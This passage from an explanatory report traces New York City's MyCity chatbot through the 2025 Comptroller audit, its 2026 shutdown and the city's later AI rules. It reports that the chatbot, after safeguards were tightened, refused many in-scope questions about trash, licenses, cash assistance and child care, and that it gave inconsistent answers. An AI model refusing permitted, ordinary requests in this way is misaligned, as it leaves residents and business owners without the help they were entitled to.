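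State Senator Kristen Gonzalez testified that the city had made "a major error" in releasing the chatbot, the citymeetings.nyc newsletter reported. She called for thorough testing and for regulation of government AI, according to the hearing summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024).

Brennan urged the city not to buy automated systems that vendors shield from independent checks by claiming trade secrets, and not to sign contracts that make the city cover a vendor's liability. She also objected that the chatbot's training data was "proprietary to the vendor". This was most likely the text OpenAI had used to train its general model, because the chatbot's business pages were public. A log of the passages used for each reply would have been more useful than the training data for finding the cause of the errors, and the city could have released one without revealing OpenAI's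 secrets.

### The extension to 311 content

Fraser told the committee that the business chatbot, his first test for 311, "seemed to work out very well for us", according to citymeetings.nyc. He said OTI planned to expand the chatbot beyond small business and would share details within a month. He was especially interested in requests for information about quality-of-life problems.

On March 10, 2025, Fraser told the Council that AI chat assistants were coming to 311. They would understand the context of a request and save people from re-entering information, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Upcoming AI enhancements for 311 system* (2025). He offered Council Member Robert Holden early access to test them.

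The NYC Comptroller found that OTI added 311 content to the MyCity chatbot that month. The chatbot now covered trash collection, cash assistance and child care as well as permits, and its users included parents and people seeking benefits. The city had expanded the chatbot's use without publishing any evidence that its answers to business owners had become reliable. Adams and his deputies had excused its 2024 errors on the grounds that it was a pilot, but OTI officials told the Comptroller's auditors in 2025 that they had no plans to move it out of beta.

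## The 2025 audit, the 2026 shutdown and what the city did next

The New York City Comptroller was the first outside body to see OTI's own records on the chatbot. Brad Lander, then comptroller, published an audit of the whole MyCity project on December 30, 2025, two days before Mamdani succeeded Adams. His auditors called MyCity a poor return on investment and wrote that the chatbot appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. OTI rejected all seven recommendations and said the auditors lacked the technical expertise to assess the program.

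### What the auditors tried

The auditors asked the chatbot routine questions about city procedures and questions that, according to press reports, it had answered badly. They also tested how it handled inappropriate content and languages other than English. They did not publish the number of questions, and they cautioned against generalizing their results to the whole system.

The auditors did publish a few examples. In one, they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information because its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics", even though trash disposal is a city government topic. When they entered the same question again, they got a detailed answer. They did not reproduce that answer, so readers can't check whether it was right.

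Small changes in wording also seemed to affect the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it gave a detailed reply when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Its answers also differed when they typed "nyc" instead of "NYC". Capitalization can matter because a language model takes in text as numbered fragments, and changing the capitals can change the fragments.

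The auditors worried that people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language would get worse service. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The chatbot could refuse a question and then answer it when someone repeated it word for word, so a single try with each wording can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. The auditors needed to enter each version many times, and they did not report doing so.

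Many of the failures were refusals. The chatbot turned away questions about trash schedules, business licenses and cash assistance, all of which it was supposed to cover. OTI's staff had themselves looked at 48 questions that it should have answered, and it had left 23 about government services unanswered, including who the mayor was and how to apply for child care. (OTI may have picked the 48 because something had gone wrong, so this isn't a refusal rate.)

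The most likely cause is the question sorting that OTI added in 2024, together with tighter safeguards, to stop the chatbot from answering beyond its sources. Such a filter can easily misclassify a badly worded question about summer camps as unrelated to the city. If so, the fix for false answers created a new but less serious problem.

The chatbot was also slow. In OTI's own performance tests, the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load, and one in ten replies to 311 questions took longer than about 12 to 16 seconds.

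The retest of the press's questions would have been the most useful part of the audit, but the auditors published no item-by-item results. OTI's reply, which they printed in full, does not mention the 2024 errors. So it is unclear whether the chatbot in 2025 still told landlords they could refuse housing vouchers, gave the right answer, or declined the question.

### OTI's 95 percent

OTI told the auditors that the chatbot's responses were over 95 percent accurate week after week, with "nearly zero hallucinations". Elsewhere in the same reply, it gave the accuracy rate as 95 to 99 percent.

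The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 and got 84.8 to 92.7 percent. They based it on the number of questions asked, while OTI had used the number of prompts recorded. If, for example, people asked 100 questions in a week, the system recorded 90 of them, and OTI's reviewers judged 86 of those answers accurate, the accuracy rate would be 96 percent by OTI's method and 86 percent by the auditors' method.

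Neither side explained why some questions were missing from OTI's count. If the chatbot had failed to answer them, the auditors were right to treat them as failures. But some of the answers may have been fine if they were only missing from the log, which would make the auditors' figure too low. OTI also excluded from its rate the responses it had categorized as "Room for Improvement", so a partly wrong answer may not have counted against the chatbot.

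Both figures appear to depend on OTI's own judgment of which answers were accurate, and neither side said whether anyone with legal training took part. OTI defined a hallucination as a false or fabricated response, including any answer that drew on content outside MyCity Business and 311. A reviewer using that definition would mostly compare an answer with the city's page. If the page omitted an exception or was a year out of date, an answer that repeated it could pass as accurate and still mislead a business owner.

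If up to 5 percent of responses were inaccurate but almost none were hallucinations, most of the inaccurate ones were probably refusals or other replies that contained nothing false. That would fit the auditors' examples, since none of the replies they described from their own tests was a false statement of law. Those tests therefore support their charge of inconsistency better than their charge of inaccuracy. For the charge of inaccuracy, they relied more on OTI's weekly reports, which had listed inaccurate responses among the problems to fix.

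The auditors also questioned the reliability of those reports, because the August report recorded no inconsistent responses and they had found some themselves. The discrepancy is weaker evidence than it seems, because OTI was reviewing real conversations, where inconsistency shows up only when people happen to ask the same question more than once.

### Seventy ratings

The two sides also disagreed about what users thought. People asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and gave 70 of the answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Fifty were thumbs-down. The auditors reported that 71 percent of the people who gave feedback were dissatisfied (50 of 70). OTI put negative feedback at about 2.25 percent of all responses. That is close to 50 divided by 2,200, so OTI probably counted roughly the same ratings but included unrated answers in the total.

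The auditors rightly objected that OTI was treating everyone who left no rating as satisfied. But their own figure may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating. About 97 percent of the questions drew no rating, so the ratings can't establish the real share of dissatisfied users.

Even a rating on every answer would not have measured how often the chatbot got the law right. An owner who asks whether employers may take a cut of tips usually doesn't know the rule, and might well give a thumbs-up to a false yes or be annoyed by a correct no. The 2,200 questions also covered subjects such as trash and child care, and OTI did not publish how many concerned the law. To measure legal accuracy, the city would have needed lawyers to grade answers to a set of legal questions, each asked several times.

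The auditors made a fairly similar recommendation, that OTI conduct "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and look in particular for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. OTI disagreed, saying it already did this. The only test record it supplied with its reply was the one-page summary from 2023. It also described weekly reviews of the chatbot's responses and monitoring for spam, offensive content and attempted fraud.

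Weekly reviews are useful, but they catch errors only on questions someone has already asked, so they can't replace red-teaming. OTI may have done more testing than it documented. It also complained, with some justification, that the auditors had relied on isolated examples without showing how representative they were. But OTI held the logs and could have published a sample of questions and answers for others to check.

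### The shutdown

In late January 2026, Mamdani held a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, for which he blamed Adams. When reporters pressed him on what he might cut, he singled out the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". He acknowledged that its cost of roughly half a million dollars could not close the gap, but cited it as an example of how the previous administration had spent money.

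Press coverage contributed directly to the decision. Dora Pekec, a spokesperson for Mayor Mamdani, told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen its reporting with THE CITY and suggested to him that cutting the chatbot could save money. The audit, published about a month earlier, may also have contributed, but Pekec is not on record as citing it.

By February 4 the chatbot was gone, 22 months after the first investigation. The city wrote on the chatbot's page that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to NYC.gov.

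"Functionally unusable" was too strong a description of the whole chatbot. Even by the auditors' lowest figure, about 85 percent of its answers counted as accurate, and someone asking about trash collection could have found it somewhat useful. The description was fairer for legal questions, because an owner couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones without checking them all.

### What the chatbot cost

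Mamdani's figure of half a million dollars is hard to interpret. He said the chatbot "was costing" the administration that much, which sounds like a running cost. But The Markup said it was unclear how much the city spent on maintenance, and that building the chatbot's foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, close to the mayor's figure.

If Mamdani meant the cost of building the chatbot, the city had already spent the money, so the shutdown saved only the cost of running it, which the city does not appear to have published. If he meant a yearly cost, the city was paying nearly $40 per question, assuming people asked about 13,000 questions a year, the pace of July and August 2025.

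The chatbot was MyCity's best-known failure but a small part of its cost, so taking it down did little to reduce the portal's overall cost. According to the Comptroller, OTI had spent more than $100 million on the portal by October 2025, through more than 120 agreements, and had requested another $80.9 million. The reported cost of the chatbot's foundations was about 0.6 percent of the money already spent.

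### AI in city agencies since the shutdown

Mamdani says he does not use ChatGPT or Claude, but his agencies still use AI. In July 2026, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* reported that the administration was not halting existing uses wholesale and was expanding some, such as sensors that analyze street traffic. City Hall said it would deploy AI only where it "demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers". The magazine asked City Hall and OTI whether they had found any use other than the chatbot inappropriate, and neither answered.

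Many of the tools that agencies reported for 2025 help employees, who can check the output before anyone relies on it. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* lists offices that used ChatGPT to draft emails and social media posts. The health department's HELIX tool can answer staff questions from approved documents. Its design is much like the MyCity chatbot's, but a health department employee is better placed to notice a wrong answer than a new restaurant owner.

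Since 2020, the city's Department of Youth and Community Development has also run a public chatbot that resembles the safer kind Los Angeles had chosen. It gives preset answers about after-school and other programs and averages 2,100 requests a day, nearly as many as the questions the MyCity chatbot received in two months. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is so large that preset answers evidently did not deter people from using the chatbot.

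Mamdani's main technology project so far has been to bring the city's software development in-house. MyCity had relied on about 50 vendors. On July 13, 2026, he announced five teams at OTI called Public Interest Technology Crews, or PIT Crews, with their own engineers, designers and user researchers. According to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, a reporter put the budget at about $5.4 million, and the Rockefeller Foundation committed more than $2 million.

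The first crew took 10 weeks to build a portal for complaints about subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to a city statement in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). People have been able to file complaints since October 1, according to the City of New York's *Click to Cancel* page. This is a good sign that OTI can deliver software with its own staff, but a complaint form is much easier to get right than the chatbot was because it collects information and doesn't have to interpret the law.

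### New rules for chatbots, and who has to follow them

On October 20, 2026, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for companies that use automated customer service, including chatbots and phone menus. Companies would have to let customers talk to a person and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026). Their systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information. A first violation would cost $525, a second $1,050 and any later one $3,500. The rule would make it a deceptive trade practice to use such a system without clearly telling consumers at the start that they are not dealing with a person, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

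The rule is not yet in force. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19 and is taking comments until December 18. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said the start date would depend on how many comments came in, and that companies would then get a transition period.

The MyCity chatbot would have had trouble meeting this standard. It identified itself as a chatbot, but it repeatedly gave incorrect information on some questions, and by 2025 it was refusing to answer questions it should have answered. A company whose chatbot did the same to its customers could face fines. The department has already sued CarGurus, a car-shopping platform, in part over what it called a misleading AI chatbot.

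The rule probably would not bind the city, however. It relies on the city's Consumer Protection Law, which covers deceptive practices in the sale, lease, rental or loan of "consumer goods or services", as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) quotes it. The city's chatbot gave free information, mostly to people asking as business owners rather than consumers. Levine also described the rule as applying to companies that do business in New York. The department has not said whether the rule would cover a city agency, so this conclusion is an inference from the law's wording.

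In 2025, the City Council passed a different law, aimed at the city's own tools. It creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to analyze the algorithmic tools agencies use, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. Council Member Gutiérrez, who had questioned Fraser about the chatbot in 2024, sponsored the law. A related bill by Menin, now the Council's speaker, also requires the office to set mandatory citywide standards.

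The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026, and its budget includes $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed. It may have opened since, but there is no known announcement. City & State describes the mandatory standards as covering privacy, fairness and transparency, but not accuracy, which was the chatbot's main problem. The office could still address wrong answers through its risk evaluations and complaints process if it chose to treat them as a risk.
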